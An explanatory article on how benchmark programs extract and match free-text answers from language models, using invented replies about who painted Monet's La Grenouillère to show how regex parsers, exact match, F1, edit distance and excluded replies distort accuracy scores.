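# Scoring free-text answers from language models: the case of the artist's name

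## What happens between a model's reply and its score?

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and a vision-language model also takes images as input. Researchers mostly test what these models know with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a recorded answer to each. A program compares the model's answers with the recorded ones and reports the share that were right. Some benchmarks use closed questions, which allow only answers listed in advance, such as yes or no, or options A to D. Others use open questions, which the model answers in its own words. Marking a free-text answer right or wrong takes several steps, and each can fail on its own. A painter's name is a convenient test case because it is short and, for most famous pictures, undisputed, yet people write it in many ways.

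### One painting, four replies

Take the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *La Grenouillère*, a view of a boating and swimming spot on the Seine that Claude Monet painted in 1869. Auguste Renoir had set up his easel beside Monet's that summer, so even a well-informed viewer has reason to weigh both names. Suppose a researcher shows the picture to a vision-language model four times, asks "Who painted this?", and gets these replies (all invented):

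- A surname: "Monet"
- A full name: "Claude Monet"
- A paragraph: "The loose strokes point to early Impressionism. Renoir worked at this spot too, and the figures are close to his, but the water looks like the work of Claude Monet, so I would give it to Monet and not to Renoir"
- A refusal to commit: "This could be by Claude Monet or by Pierre-Auguste Renoir. I cannot tell from the image which of them painted it"

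The reply is the whole text that the model returns, including any reasoning it shows. The next step is extraction, finding the part of the reply that states the final answer. The surname and the full name need no extraction, because the whole reply is the answer. The paragraph is harder, because a program that takes either the first or the last painter mentioned gets Renoir, although any human reader can see that the answer is Monet. A good program should extract nothing from the refusal, because it is an abstention, a reply that declines to give an answer.

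The next step is matching, in which the program decides whether the extracted answer names the same person as the reference answer in the test data, here "Claude Monet". "Monet" is an alias, another accepted name for the same man, but the program can treat it as one only if someone has supplied that information. The strictest rule, exact match, accepts an answer only if it equals a reference string after some simple clean-up. Researchers call the program that extracts the answer, and sometimes also matches it, a parser. Each answer then gets a score, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the average over all questions is the model's accuracy.

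*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines scoring formally. A model F receives a question Q and returns a response R = F(Q). Scoring means deciding whether R belongs to A_Q, the set of all correct responses to Q. If A_Q has only one member, comparing two strings is enough. For *La Grenouillère*, A_Q contains "Monet", "Claude Monet", "It's a Monet" and every possible paragraph that concludes the artist is Monet, so nobody can write out the full set. The pipeline instead extracts a name from R and uses a list of aliases in place of A_Q.

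How well the shortcut works depends on the rule. The *Standard Scorers* page from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, documents the rules built into its testing tool, Inspect. Three of them are simple enough to apply by hand. The first requires the whole reply to equal the reference, the second requires the reply to end with the reference, and the third requires the reference to appear somewhere in the reply. The table shows how each rule scores the four replies, first with "Claude Monet" as the reference and then with "Monet".

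| Rule | Reference | Surname | Full name | Paragraph | Refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | | right | right | right | no answer | 75% |
| Whole reply equals reference | Claude Monet | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 25% |
| Reply ends with reference | Claude Monet | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 25% |
| Reference appears anywhere | Claude Monet | wrong | right | right | right | 75% |
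| Whole reply equals reference | Monet | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 25% |
| Reply ends with reference | Monet | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Reference appears anywhere | Monet | right | right | right | right | 100% |

The same four replies score anywhere from 25% to 100% depending on the combination, and no combination agrees with the human reader on all four. Searching for "Claude Monet" anywhere in the reply gives the same total as the human reader, 75%, but only because two mistakes cancel out. The search rejects the surname, which is a false rejection (a correct answer scored as wrong), and accepts the refusal, which is a false acceptance. An accuracy figure that matches the human reader's is therefore weak evidence that the scoring is right. Supplying both names as references helps exact match with the short replies but not with the paragraph-length one.

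### Three ways to get a zero

A score of zero may mean that the model does not know the painter, and so names Sisley or nobody. The parser may also have missed the answer in the reply or extracted the wrong name, as happens with the paragraph about Renoir and Monet. Or the parser may have extracted the right name and the matching rule rejected it, as exact match does when it compares "Monet" with "Claude Monet". Extraction and matching errors are measurement errors rather than gaps in the model's knowledge, and a researcher who has kept the replies can correct them later without running the model again.

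In practice, either of these two kinds of scoring error can account for nearly all the points a model loses. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, told 36 models to end their replies with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, and then scored the replies with a conventional parser. They compared these scores with right-or-wrong labels from a large language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On mathematics questions, conventional scoring lowered the result for Meta's Llama-3 70B by 30.4 percentage points, 29.0 of them because the parser could not find an answer. On questions about a given passage of text, Google's Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points, practically all of them in matching. It had put its answers in the required place, but models that did so often wrote too much for a rule that compares wording.

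Neither task involves paintings, and there is no reason to expect losses of that size when the answer is a painter's name. But the two models lost nearly the same amount for unrelated reasons, and an accuracy figure alone would not have shown that. A better search for the answer in each reply would have raised Llama's score a lot and Gemma's hardly at all.

Scoring errors can also raise a model's score. If the reference answer is "Claude Monet" and the model replies "Renoir painted this, although many people would say Claude Monet", a rule that accepts any reply containing the reference answer will mark the reply correct.

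### When there is no answer to match

Even a human grader finds it awkward to score a reply that names two possible painters, one of them correct, and refuses to choose. In *ArtSeek*, a system that answers questions about artworks, Fanelli, Vessio and Castellano (2025) gave such replies zero, the same as a wrong answer, reasoning that the reference shows the answer could be determined. They concede that a curator would treat an invented answer differently from an admission of ignorance. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) describes a different practice at the AI Security Institute, where graders mark "no answer" separately and the institute looks at the share of correct answers both among all questions and among those the model attempted. For attributing paintings, the separate mark seems clearly better, since a wrong name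 on a museum label does more harm than a blank.

Benchmarks also differ in how they score replies that the parser cannot read. Under the AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, a reply without the expected pattern counts as incorrect and stays in the total. Inspect records the reason, with separate codes for a bad format, a refusal and an empty reply. When the unreadable text comes from a model grader (a language model that judges another model's answer), Inspect leaves the item out of the accuracy figure, because the grader failed rather than the tested model. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, tries one fallback rule before counting an unreadable reply as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), which tests vision-language models on Japanese medical licensing questions, defines refusals and unreadable replies separately but marks both as incorrect. *AusClinBench* (2026), on Australian clinical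 policy, reports unreadable replies separately and excludes them from scoring.

This choice can change a model's accuracy. Suppose a parser reads the first three replies about *La Grenouillère* correctly and finds no name in the refusal. The model's accuracy is 75% if the refusal counts as wrong and 100% if it is excluded.

*JMed48k* argues for counting every reply, because a model could otherwise raise its accuracy by abstaining on difficult items. This is a good argument about refusals, but it is much weaker for a reply that names the right painter in a format the parser cannot read. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is a skill worth testing, but argue that it should not distort a measurement of something else, such as factual knowledge. That seems right for a test of who painted what, though somebody building a catalogue that can store only a bare name might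 reasonably count such a reply as wrong. In either case, a researcher who publishes the number of refusals and unreadable replies lets others calculate the accuracy with these replies counted or left out.

### Why a program has to do it

A patient human reader would avoid most of these errors and is the obvious choice for scoring four replies, but a large study can produce too many to score by hand. *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested six vision-language models on 39,530 paintings by 128 artists from WikiArt, a public image collection. One open question per painting would have produced 237,180 replies across the six models.

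Checking a painter's name may take a person ten seconds, so grading one reply per painting would take about 660 hours. Chandak and colleagues' human graders spent more than a minute on each response, but they faced specialist questions and made heavy use of web search and calculators. At one minute each, the paintings would take about 3,950 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Fu and colleagues also had three image generators imitate every painting, which would quadruple the work, and each new model adds another batch of replies.

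Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also concluded that having experts grade all of their answers, which are longer, costs too much and takes too long. Their experts grade a smaller sample, and they use those grades to check an automatic grader.

### The argument against asking openly

Fu and colleagues therefore needed replies that a program could score. They considered asking models to name the artist but decided against it, arguing that a model may answer an open question with reasoning from which the name is hard to extract. They grant that it can help to instruct the model to give only the name, or to end an explanation with the name in brackets. But the model may still give either the surname or the full name, which they conclude makes parsing the replies "complex and error prone".

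The argument identifies two real weak points, since reasoning complicates extraction and a surname complicates matching. The paragraph and the one-word reply about *La Grenouillère* show how each problem arises. Fanelli and colleagues had a similar worry when they used an open question to have a model identify paintings. They expected that a string match "would badly under-count" the correct identifications, so they had a second language model do the matching. Fu and colleagues kept the simple program and gave up the open question instead.

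Fu and colleagues assert the difficulty but do not measure it. They report no trial run with an open question, no count of replies that a parser misread and no comparison with a human reader. Their argument depends on how often a parser makes mistakes. Misreading one reply in a thousand would hardly affect a comparison of six models, while misreading one in five would ruin it, especially if some models write awkward replies more often than others. The matching problem is also limited in their case, since every correct answer is one of 128 known people. Fu and colleagues themselves write, among the limitations of their study, that open questions would be interesting because they could show whether a model credits a painting to somebody else.

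### Ways round the problem

Researchers can make replies easier to score in several ways. They can let the model reason freely but tell it to end with a set phrase, such as "Final answer:", so that a program can find the answer with a regular expression (a text pattern to search for). They can require a structured record with, say, a field called "artist", and can enforce that format with constrained decoding, which blocks, at each step of generation, every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break it. They can list several painters and ask the model to choose one. They can also name a single painter and ask a yes-or-no question about whether the picture is by that person, as Fu and colleagues did, once with the right painter and once with a wrong one.

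All of these make parsing easier by restricting the model's reply, though to different degrees. With a fixed ending, the model still has to produce the name, and the researcher relies on it to follow the instruction. A strict format also keeps the question open-ended, but it might change how well the model answers. An answer list includes the right name, so the task, as Chandak and colleagues point out, shifts from generating an answer to telling a correct one from incorrect ones. Nor does a list guarantee clean scoring. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistencies in the evaluation of multiple-choice answers, which should be easier to score. A yes-or-no reply is the simplest to score, but a "no" doesn't show whom the model would have named.

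The more tightly a researcher controls the reply, the less the score measures whether the model can name the painter unprompted. Whether that control is worthwhile depends on how many open replies a good parser would get wrong.

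## How does a program find the answer inside a long reply?

A parser built on regular expressions first searches for the ending that the prompt specified. If that is missing, it tries looser patterns, and if those fail too, it either guesses or returns no answer. For a painter's name, this takes a few lines of code. The difficult cases are replies that mention several painters and replies that don't end as instructed.

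### From a requested ending to a last resort

A prompt can ask the model to finish with "Final answer:" and the artist's name. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used this ending and extracted the answer with the pattern `Final answer:\s*(.+)`. The program looks for the exact words "Final answer:", skips any spaces or line breaks after them (`\s*`), and captures the text that follows, up to the end of the line (`(.+)`). From "Final answer: Claude Monet" it returns "Claude Monet". It ignores any names that come before the marker.

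It also misses small departures from the format. A model that writes the marker in bold may put asterisks between "answer" and the colon, and the pattern then finds nothing. "The final answer is Claude Monet" fails too. Parsers therefore usually hold a ranked list of patterns and stop at the first that matches. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, sets out such a list in full. Its models had to finish with "the answer is" and the complete wording of an option, so the program had to pull out a phrase, much as it would with a painter's name. Where a pattern matched more than once, the program took the last match. It worked in this order:

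1. Take what follows "answer is".
2. Failing that, take what follows "Answer:" or "answer:".
3. Failing that, search the reply for the wording of any listed option.
4. Failing that, take the last sentence.
5. If there is still nothing, pick an option at random.

On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the first step found an answer in more than 95% of replies for 10 of the 13 models. The lowest rate was 73%, for a small DeepSeek model. The program fell back on the last sentence for 17% of that model's replies, partly because the model left out spaces. Across all models, the program picked an answer at random once.

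That near-absence of failures is weak evidence of accuracy, because almost every reply has a last sentence. The counts show how often each step fired, but a step can fire on the wrong text. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual check of 500 replies for its own layered parser. The parser extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. So a ranked list can work very well, at least in arithmetic, where models often put the result in a box.

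For paintings, the third step would become a search for any name on a list of artists, such as the 128 in Fu and colleagues' study. This would find the answer in "so I would give it to Monet", but it would miss any painter who isn't on the list, and it would need a rule for replies that contain several names. When the search finds no name, recording "no match" is more useful than picking one at random, because someone can then read the reply.

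Researchers can run both a strict and a flexible extraction procedure over the same replies instead of choosing one in advance. lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing program, supports this and prints a separate score for each. If the two scores are far apart, the extraction needs checking before anyone compares models. Regular expressions are also still in ordinary use, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists them for two multiple-choice tests, including MMMU Pro, which uses images.

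### A reply that mentions three painters

Here is an invented reply to "Who painted this?", again about *La Grenouillère*:

> The dark accents in the figures suggest Manet at first. But the water consists of short, separate strokes, and that points to Monet.
>
> Final answer: Claude Monet
>
> Renoir painted this view the same summer, but this is not his version.

A rule that returns the first artist named in the reply gets Manet, one that returns the last gets Renoir, and the anchored rule gets "Claude Monet". Without the closing remark, returning the last artist named would also have been right. This generally works better than returning the first, because a conclusion tends to follow the reasoning, but it depends on the model adding nothing after its conclusion.

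Each reply in the table begins with the opening sentence about Manet, but the text after it varies. A slash marks a new line. If "Final answer:" appears more than once, the anchored rule here uses the last one.

| Rest of the reply | Human reader | First name | Last name | Anchored rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer: Claude Monet / Renoir painted this view too | Monet | Manet | Renoir | Claude Monet |
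| Final answer: not Renoir but Monet | Monet | Manet | Monet | not Renoir but Monet |
| Final answer: Monet, or possibly Renoir | Monet, with a doubt | Manet | Renoir | Monet, or possibly Renoir |
| Final answer: Manet / No, the water rules that out / Final answer: Monet | Monet | Manet | Monet | Monet |
| I would give it to Monet and not to Renoir | Monet | Manet | Renoir | nothing |
| It could be by Monet or by Renoir, who (length limit) | no answer | Manet | Renoir | nothing |

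Taking the first artist named in the reply gives the wrong answer every time. Taking the last gives the right answer twice, but one of those depends on word order and would have been wrong if the reply had said "Monet, not Renoir". A programmer can add a rule to skip any name that follows "not", but models also write "too loose for Renoir" or "Renoir can be ruled out", and each wording needs its own rule.

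Hedged answers are harder to handle because even a perfect pattern extracts the hedge along with the name. The anchored rule returns "Monet, or possibly Renoir", and a search for the reference answer will match that text just as it matched the refusal to choose between the two painters. A simple safeguard is to count the artists named in the extracted text and set aside any reply with more than one. The researcher has to decide whether a hedged answer deserves credit, preferably before seeing which models hedge.

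The program takes the last match because a model may correct itself partway through a reply, and Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed their rules this way for that reason in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*. This works only if the model repeats the marker with its new answer. If it writes "Final answer: Manet" and adds on the next line that the picture must be a Monet after all, the anchored rule still returns Manet.

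A rule that always looks for some answer can extract a wrong one from a cut-off reply. Jo and colleagues limited replies to 4,096 tokens, and depending on the model, between 2.8% and 6.8% of them stopped before the reasoning was complete, mostly because the model had started repeating itself. For Qwen3-8B, they used a rule that takes the last single capital letter as the chosen option. It extracted a wrong answer from 53.6% of the unfinished replies and found no answer in only 4.4%. A rule that takes the last artist named would make the same mistake with paintings, recording whichever artist the model was discussing when the text ran out. The anchored rule correctly returns nothing in this case. The software that runs a model usually records whether it hit the length limit, so a researcher can find these replies without pattern matching and run the question again with a higher limit.

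### Same replies, different scores

The choice of extraction rule can affect scores more than the differences between models do. Jo and colleagues applied several rules to replies from five reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before answering. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% with a strict rule that accepted a few phrasings such as "The answer is", and 68.4% with a rule that also accepted variants such as "should be the answer". The rule also changed how models ranked. On the older and easier MMLU, the smallest of three Qwen3 models ranked first under the strict rule and last under the broader one. *xFinder* (2024) had already found that rankings changed when answers were extracted with different testing frameworks' patterns and other settings were held constant.

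Multiple choice is a poor guide to painters' names because the program is often looking for a single letter. Jo and colleagues' closest test is TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions with long lists of accepted aliases. They compared their broader rule with a method that gives the model the question and its own reasoning again, adds "Answer:", and lets it complete the line. Ordinary string matching then scores the short completion, so no pattern is needed to search the reasoning. All five models scored higher with this method, by between 2.8 and 20.2 percentage points. Both methods could use the aliases, so most of the gain probably comes from finding the answer, though a shorter answer is also easier to match.

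A rise of 20 points means the parser had been causing a serious, hidden loss. But that loss came from searching long deliberations for an answer that could take many forms. If models end their replies as requested, a parser should have much less to search.

### What 36 models lost, and where

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran the largest test of that. Their models ranged from 135 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), and each answered questions from 15 tasks. Six tasks were multiple-choice, five were mathematics problems with a free-text solution, and four were what the researchers call context extraction, where the model reads a passage and copies out the words that answer a question. Models could reason before the final line, within a limit of 2,048 tokens.

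After extraction, each kind of task had its own matching rule. Multiple choice used exact match, mathematics used a program that compares expressions, and context extraction used ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. The labels used as the standard for comparison came from Nemotron-Super, a large language model that was given the question, the reference answer and the whole reply.

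Because everything else depends on Nemotron's labels, 11 people independently labelled a random sample, producing 3,212 labels in all. They disagreed with Nemotron in 80 cases. A third of these were answers that a reasonable person could have judged either way, and 22% were long replies with several intermediate answers that confused the model. Another 19% were plain misreadings by the humans, and 17% were plain misreadings by Nemotron. The model's labels are therefore a decent substitute for a careful human reader's, but no better.

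The losses vary greatly by model and task. In the table, a loss "in extraction" means the pattern found no answer in a correct reply, and the rest of the difference counts as a loss in matching. Rank is the model's average place among the 36 models.

| Model | Task | Change in score (points) | In extraction | In matching | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | Context extraction | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |
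| Llama-3 70B | Context extraction | −18.4 | −0.1 | −18.3 | up 6.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | Mathematics | −5.4 | −0.8 | −4.6 | up 4.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | Multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |

Llama-3 70B lost 18.4 points on context extraction but still rose in the ranking because other models lost more. Gemma-3 4B climbed six places on multiple choice with an almost unchanged score, so a model's rank can be badly wrong even when its own score is fine.

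Extraction can also fail more often on a larger model's replies than on a smaller one's. On MATH, one of the mathematics tasks, the pattern found no answer in 92.1% of Llama-3 70B's replies, against 18.5% of Llama-3 8B's. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, also found distorted scores on MMLU. Gemma-3 27B ranked above Qwen-3 32B when the replies were scored with regular expressions, but below it when they were graded by humans or by a model. The report attributes the distortion to variations in formatting, such as bold, italic and boxed text. It shares authors with *BERT-as-a-Judge*, so its confirmation is not fully independent.

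The context extraction results are the most relevant to painters' names, and they are encouraging about extraction itself. On HotpotQA, where the answers are often names of people, places or works, the pattern failed on fewer than 5% of replies for 31 of the 36 models. The other five models all had 3 billion parameters or fewer. Current models are stronger than any of the 36, and there is little reason to expect them to have more trouble with a two-word ending.

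Whether a failure counts as an extraction error or a matching error can depend on the pattern. `(.+)` captures the entire rest of the line. If a model writes "Final answer: The painting is by Claude Monet", the program extracts the whole sentence, and its failure to match "Claude Monet" counts as a matching error. A narrower pattern that accepted only a bare name would find nothing, and the same reply would count as an extraction error. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give an example from mathematics in which Falcon-3 7B ended with the correct answer, 45, wrapped in formatting commands. The pattern captured the answer, but the comparison rejected it. Llama-3 1B produced a true extraction failure. Asked what the abbreviation ISA stood for in a psychology passage, it gave the right name, Identity Structure Analysis, at the start of a long sentence but never wrote a final line.

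### Reading the whole reply instead

The same team's solution, BERT-as-a-Judge, has no extraction step. It is an encoder, a model that classifies text instead of writing a reply. It receives the question, the full reply and the reference answer, estimates the probability that the reply is correct, and counts the reply as correct if that probability is above 0.5. With 210 million parameters, it is small enough to judge a reply in about a fifth of a second on a laptop. The team trained it on roughly a million replies labelled by Nemotron.

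On HotpotQA, the encoder agreed with Nemotron's labels for 90.8% of replies, against 75.6% for the regular expression with its matching rule. On SQuAD-v2, another set of questions about passages, the figures were 89.3% and 72.3%. The encoder's training data included questions from both sets, which might have raised its scores, but it also reached 88.2% on both CoQA and DROP, two passage-based tasks it had not trained on. The regular expression reached 67.0% on CoQA and 77.0% on DROP.

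These figures measure agreement with another model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues offer a formula for converting them into agreement with people:

A_H = (2ρ − 1) × A_S + 1 − ρ

A_S is the method's agreement with Nemotron's labels, ρ is how often those labels agree with human ones, and A_H is the method's estimated agreement with humans. A method agrees with the human label when it matches a correct Nemotron label or differs from an incorrect one, and the formula adds the probabilities of these two cases. For HotpotQA, ρ is 0.967, so A_H is 88.1% for the encoder and 73.9% for the regular expression.

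The formula assumes that a method is equally likely to agree with Nemotron whether Nemotron is right or wrong. That is doubtful for an encoder that learned from Nemotron, since it may have learned the mistakes too. If the encoder repeated all of them, its agreement with humans on HotpotQA would be 90.8 − 3.3 = 87.5%. It would still do better than the regular expression, but it would misjudge more than one reply in ten.

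To save computation, the team also tried using the encoder only on replies where the pattern found nothing. On context extraction, this raised agreement from 73.0% to 75.2%, while using the encoder for every reply raised it to 89.2%. Most of the bad scores were for replies where the pattern had found something. Adding more fallback patterns is therefore unlikely to help much with short factual answers, because more agreement is lost later, when the program compares the extracted text with the reference.

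### The replies that drop out

No list of patterns can parse every reply, and researchers often leave out the ones it misses. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how well 80 models judge their own certainty on MMLU-Pro. Each reply had to contain a short explanation, an option letter and a confidence figure from 0 to 100. The parser tried a list of patterns, from "Answer:" down to phrases such as "the closest is". The researchers dropped the replies it could not parse, on average 17% of the total.

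That figure does not measure only failed answer extraction, because replies with a readable answer were also discarded if they lacked a confidence rating. The causes that Tao and colleagues list would also apply to questions about paintings: answers implied but not stated, reasoning that reached the length limit, empty replies, and formats that the patterns did not cover. They acknowledge that some of the discarded replies may have been correct.

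Dropping unreadable replies can bias a model's score as well as shrink the sample. Tao and colleagues note that among smaller models, breaking the format goes together with getting the answer wrong, so dropping such replies makes a weak model look better than it is. Failed extraction can also make a model look worse. On MATH, the pattern found nothing in 92.1% of Llama-3 70B's replies, which lowered the model's score by 71.5 points, so more than three quarters of the unreadable replies were correct.

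The smallest model in the calibration study, Qwen3-0.6B, lost up to 5,000 of its 12,032 replies. To show that the results were still reliable, Tao and colleagues drew random subsets of different sizes from GPT-4.1-Mini's replies, balanced by subject, and found that the measures stabilized once a subset contained half the questions. This test shows that 7,000 questions are enough, but not that the 7,000 remaining replies resemble the 5,000 lost ones, because the subsets were drawn at random and the replies may not have been lost at random.

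*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* defends leaving unreadable replies out of the accuracy figure on different grounds. Nearly half of its unreadable replies gave contradictory answers, and others gave the answer somewhere within thousands of tokens or repeated a character endlessly. The paper calls these genuine failures of the model and concludes that excluding them was right. That seems backwards, since a failure by the model is a reason to count the reply as wrong. Excluding them hardly matters here because they make up only 1.3% of replies, but it would matter at 17%.

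If a program can extract answers from 83 of a model's replies about 100 paintings, and 50 of those answers are correct, excluding the other 17 replies gives a reported accuracy of 60%. Accuracy over all 100 paintings could be anywhere from 50%, if every excluded reply was wrong, to 67%, if every one was right. Another model will have different replies excluded, so the two scores will cover different sets of paintings. The excluded paintings are probably also harder, because replies about paintings that are difficult to attribute tend to contain the long comparisons and hedges that parsers read badly. Reading the 17 excluded replies would take a few minutes and resolve most of these problems.

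## When do two strings name the same artist?

After extracting a name, a program still has to decide whether it refers to the same artist as the reference answer, and comparing spellings is unreliable. "Raffaello Sanzio" and "Raphael" are the same painter, though the two strings have no word in common. "Raphael Kirchner" contains "Raphael" but refers to an Austrian illustrator who worked about four centuries later.

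Both men are on the list of 128 painters that Fu and colleagues used, as is the German Expressionist Ernst Ludwig Kirchner. Anyone who asked a model an open question about the same pictures would use these 128 names as reference answers, so the list is a fair test of matching rules.

### How painters' names vary

Librarians dealt with this problem long before AI researchers did. The Getty Research Institute maintains the Union List of Artist Names (ULAN), a database that gathers all of an artist's names in one record. Its *Editorial Rules* cover most of the ways two correct names for an artist can differ. The table applies these rules to painters on the list.

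| Kind of variation | Name on the list | Another name for the same painter |
|---|---|---|
| Surname alone | Francisco Goya | Goya |
| Fuller name | Francisco Goya | Francisco José de Goya y Lucientes |
| Initials | William Turner | J. M. W. Turner |
| Birth name | El Greco | Domenikos Theotokopoulos |
| Baptismal name | Fra Angelico | Guido di Piero |
| Names from different periods | Katsushika Hokusai | Shunro, Sori, Taito |
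| Translation | Raphael | Raffaello, Raffael, Rafael |
| Transliteration | Ivan Shishkin | Schischkin, Chichkine, Szyszkin |
| Accents | Albrecht Durer | Albrecht Dürer |

Birth names can also overlap with other painters' names. Caravaggio, who is not on the list, was born Michelangelo Merisi, so a reply that gives his full name begins with "Michelangelo", the name of a painter who is on the list.

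Relatives who share a name cause a similar problem. The list includes Lucas Cranach the Elder, whose son was a painter of the same name, and Hans Holbein the Younger, whose father was too. Getty's examples include four British printmakers named John Harris, two of them father and son, so "John Harris" alone could mean any of the four.

Some phrases added to an artist's name credit the picture to someone else. Under Getty's guidelines for museum cataloguers, "workshop of Rembrandt" means an unknown artist who worked under Rembrandt's name, and "follower of Rembrandt" means an unknown artist of his time or shortly after who was strongly influenced by his style but was not necessarily his pupil. A reply with either phrase is wrong if the reference answer is Rembrandt. "Attributed to Rembrandt" does credit Rembrandt, with some doubt, while "formerly attributed to Rembrandt" means that scholars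 generally no longer credit him. Rembrandt's students imitated him closely, and as Fu and colleagues recount, a research project that began in 1968 reassessed hundreds of works and downgraded many of them.

The program should reject answers that put "follower of" in front of a name, but not every answer containing "follower", because the word can be part of what one artist is called. Getty's *Person/Corporate Body Authority* guidelines mention the "Lippi-Pesellino Follower", a label scholars devised for a painter whose hand they recognize but whose name they don't know.

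Sometimes even specialists cannot tell whether two names belong to one person. Most specialists accept that the anonymous Master of Flémalle was Robert Campin, so ULAN lists both names in one record. Barthélemy d'Eyck may have been the Master of King René of Anjou, but nobody has established this, so ULAN has two separate records.

### What clean-up fixes and what it breaks

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) defines exact match as accepting an answer only if it is identical to one of the reference answers. Scorers usually put the text in lower case and remove punctuation and articles before comparing, as *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) describes.

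Deleting punctuation works for "Claude Monet." with a full stop, but it can cause correct hyphenated names to be rejected. Fu and colleagues' list leaves out hyphens, as in "Pierre Auguste Renoir" and "Edward Burne Jones". If the program deletes the hyphen from "Pierre-Auguste Renoir", it gets "pierreauguste renoir", which does not match "pierre auguste renoir". At least seven painters on the list normally have a hyphen in their names, and exact match would reject the usual spelling of all of them. Kamalloo and colleagues found the same fault in general questions, where "s-block" failed to match "s block". Replacing each hyphen with a space fixes the problem.

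Lowercasing and removing periods turns "M.C. Escher" into "mc escher" but "M. C. Escher" into "m c escher", so the program should join adjacent single letters before comparing names.

The list is also inconsistent about accents. It has "Salvador Dalí" with an accent but "Paul Cezanne" and "Albrecht Durer" without, so exact match would reject the correct spelling "Albrecht Dürer". Removing accents from both strings fixes this, unless one of them uses the alternative German spelling "Duerer".

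One of Fu and colleagues' tables prints Joaquín Sorolla's name correctly, but three others print "JoaquãN Sorolla". Computers commonly store the letter "í" as two bytes. A program probably read these as separate characters, "Ã" and an invisible hyphen, and another routine then capitalized the name. Removing the accent doesn't fix the error, because it gives "joaquan". If the garbled version were the reference answer, exact match would give every model zero on every Sorolla, even when the model named him correctly. A quick look through the 128 labels before the test would catch this.

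### Looser rules

Clean-up cannot supply a missing first name or turn "Raffael" into "Raphael". Programmers therefore relax the comparison, usually in one of three ways.

**Substring match** accepts an answer if the reference appears anywhere in it, so "Rembrandt van Rijn" matches the reference "Rembrandt". If the references are surnames, "Francisco Goya" also matches "Francis" (for Sam Francis), and "Théodore Géricault" matches "Doré" (for Gustave Doré) once accents are removed. "Dante Gabriel Rossetti, a Pre-Raphaelite" matches "Raphael". Requiring whole words prevents these three errors, but "Raphael Kirchner" and "Anton Raphael Mengs" still match "Raphael".

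**Word-overlap F1** gives a score between 0 and 1. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. For names without repeated words, it simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)

If there are several reference answers, the program takes the best score. Suppose a model replies "Kirchner". Against "Raphael Kirchner", the precision is 1 and the recall is 1/2, so F1 = 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67. Against "Ernst Ludwig Kirchner", the recall is only 1/3, and F1 = 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.50. The program would therefore score the illustrator higher than the much better-known Expressionist because the illustrator's name is one word shorter.

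**Edit distance** is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Dividing this number by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. "Raffael" needs two substitutions to become "Raphael", and both have seven letters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/7 ≈ 0.71.

The next table runs the three rules on ten pairs, after the usual clean-up. Exact match rejects all ten.

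| Answer | Reference | Same painter? | Reference inside answer | F1 | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goya | Francisco Goya | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Rembrandt van Rijn | Rembrandt | yes | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Raffael | Raphael | yes | no | 0 | 0.71 |
| Domenikos Theotokopoulos | El Greco | yes | no | 0 | 0.17 |
| Kirchner | Ernst Ludwig Kirchner | unclear | no | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Kirchner | Raphael Kirchner | unclear | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
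| Raphael Kirchner | Raphael | no | yes | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Follower of Rembrandt | Rembrandt | no | yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Hans Holbein the Elder | Hans Holbein the Younger | no | no | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Manet | Monet | no | no | 0 | 0.80 |

F1 gives "Rembrandt van Rijn" and "Follower of Rembrandt" the same score, because each has three words and shares one with the reference. It also scores "Goya" the same as the name of Holbein's father. So no threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones, even in a table this small. Averaging F1 scores avoids a threshold but gives credit for wrong answers, such as half a point for "Henri Martin" when the artist is Henri Matisse. Bulian and colleagues warn against reading F1 as a gradual rating, in which an answer scoring 0.6 would be twice as correct as one scoring 0.3.

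A correct answer can share no words with the reference. This also happens outside art. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives a historical example in which "The early Polish state" scores zero against "Poland".

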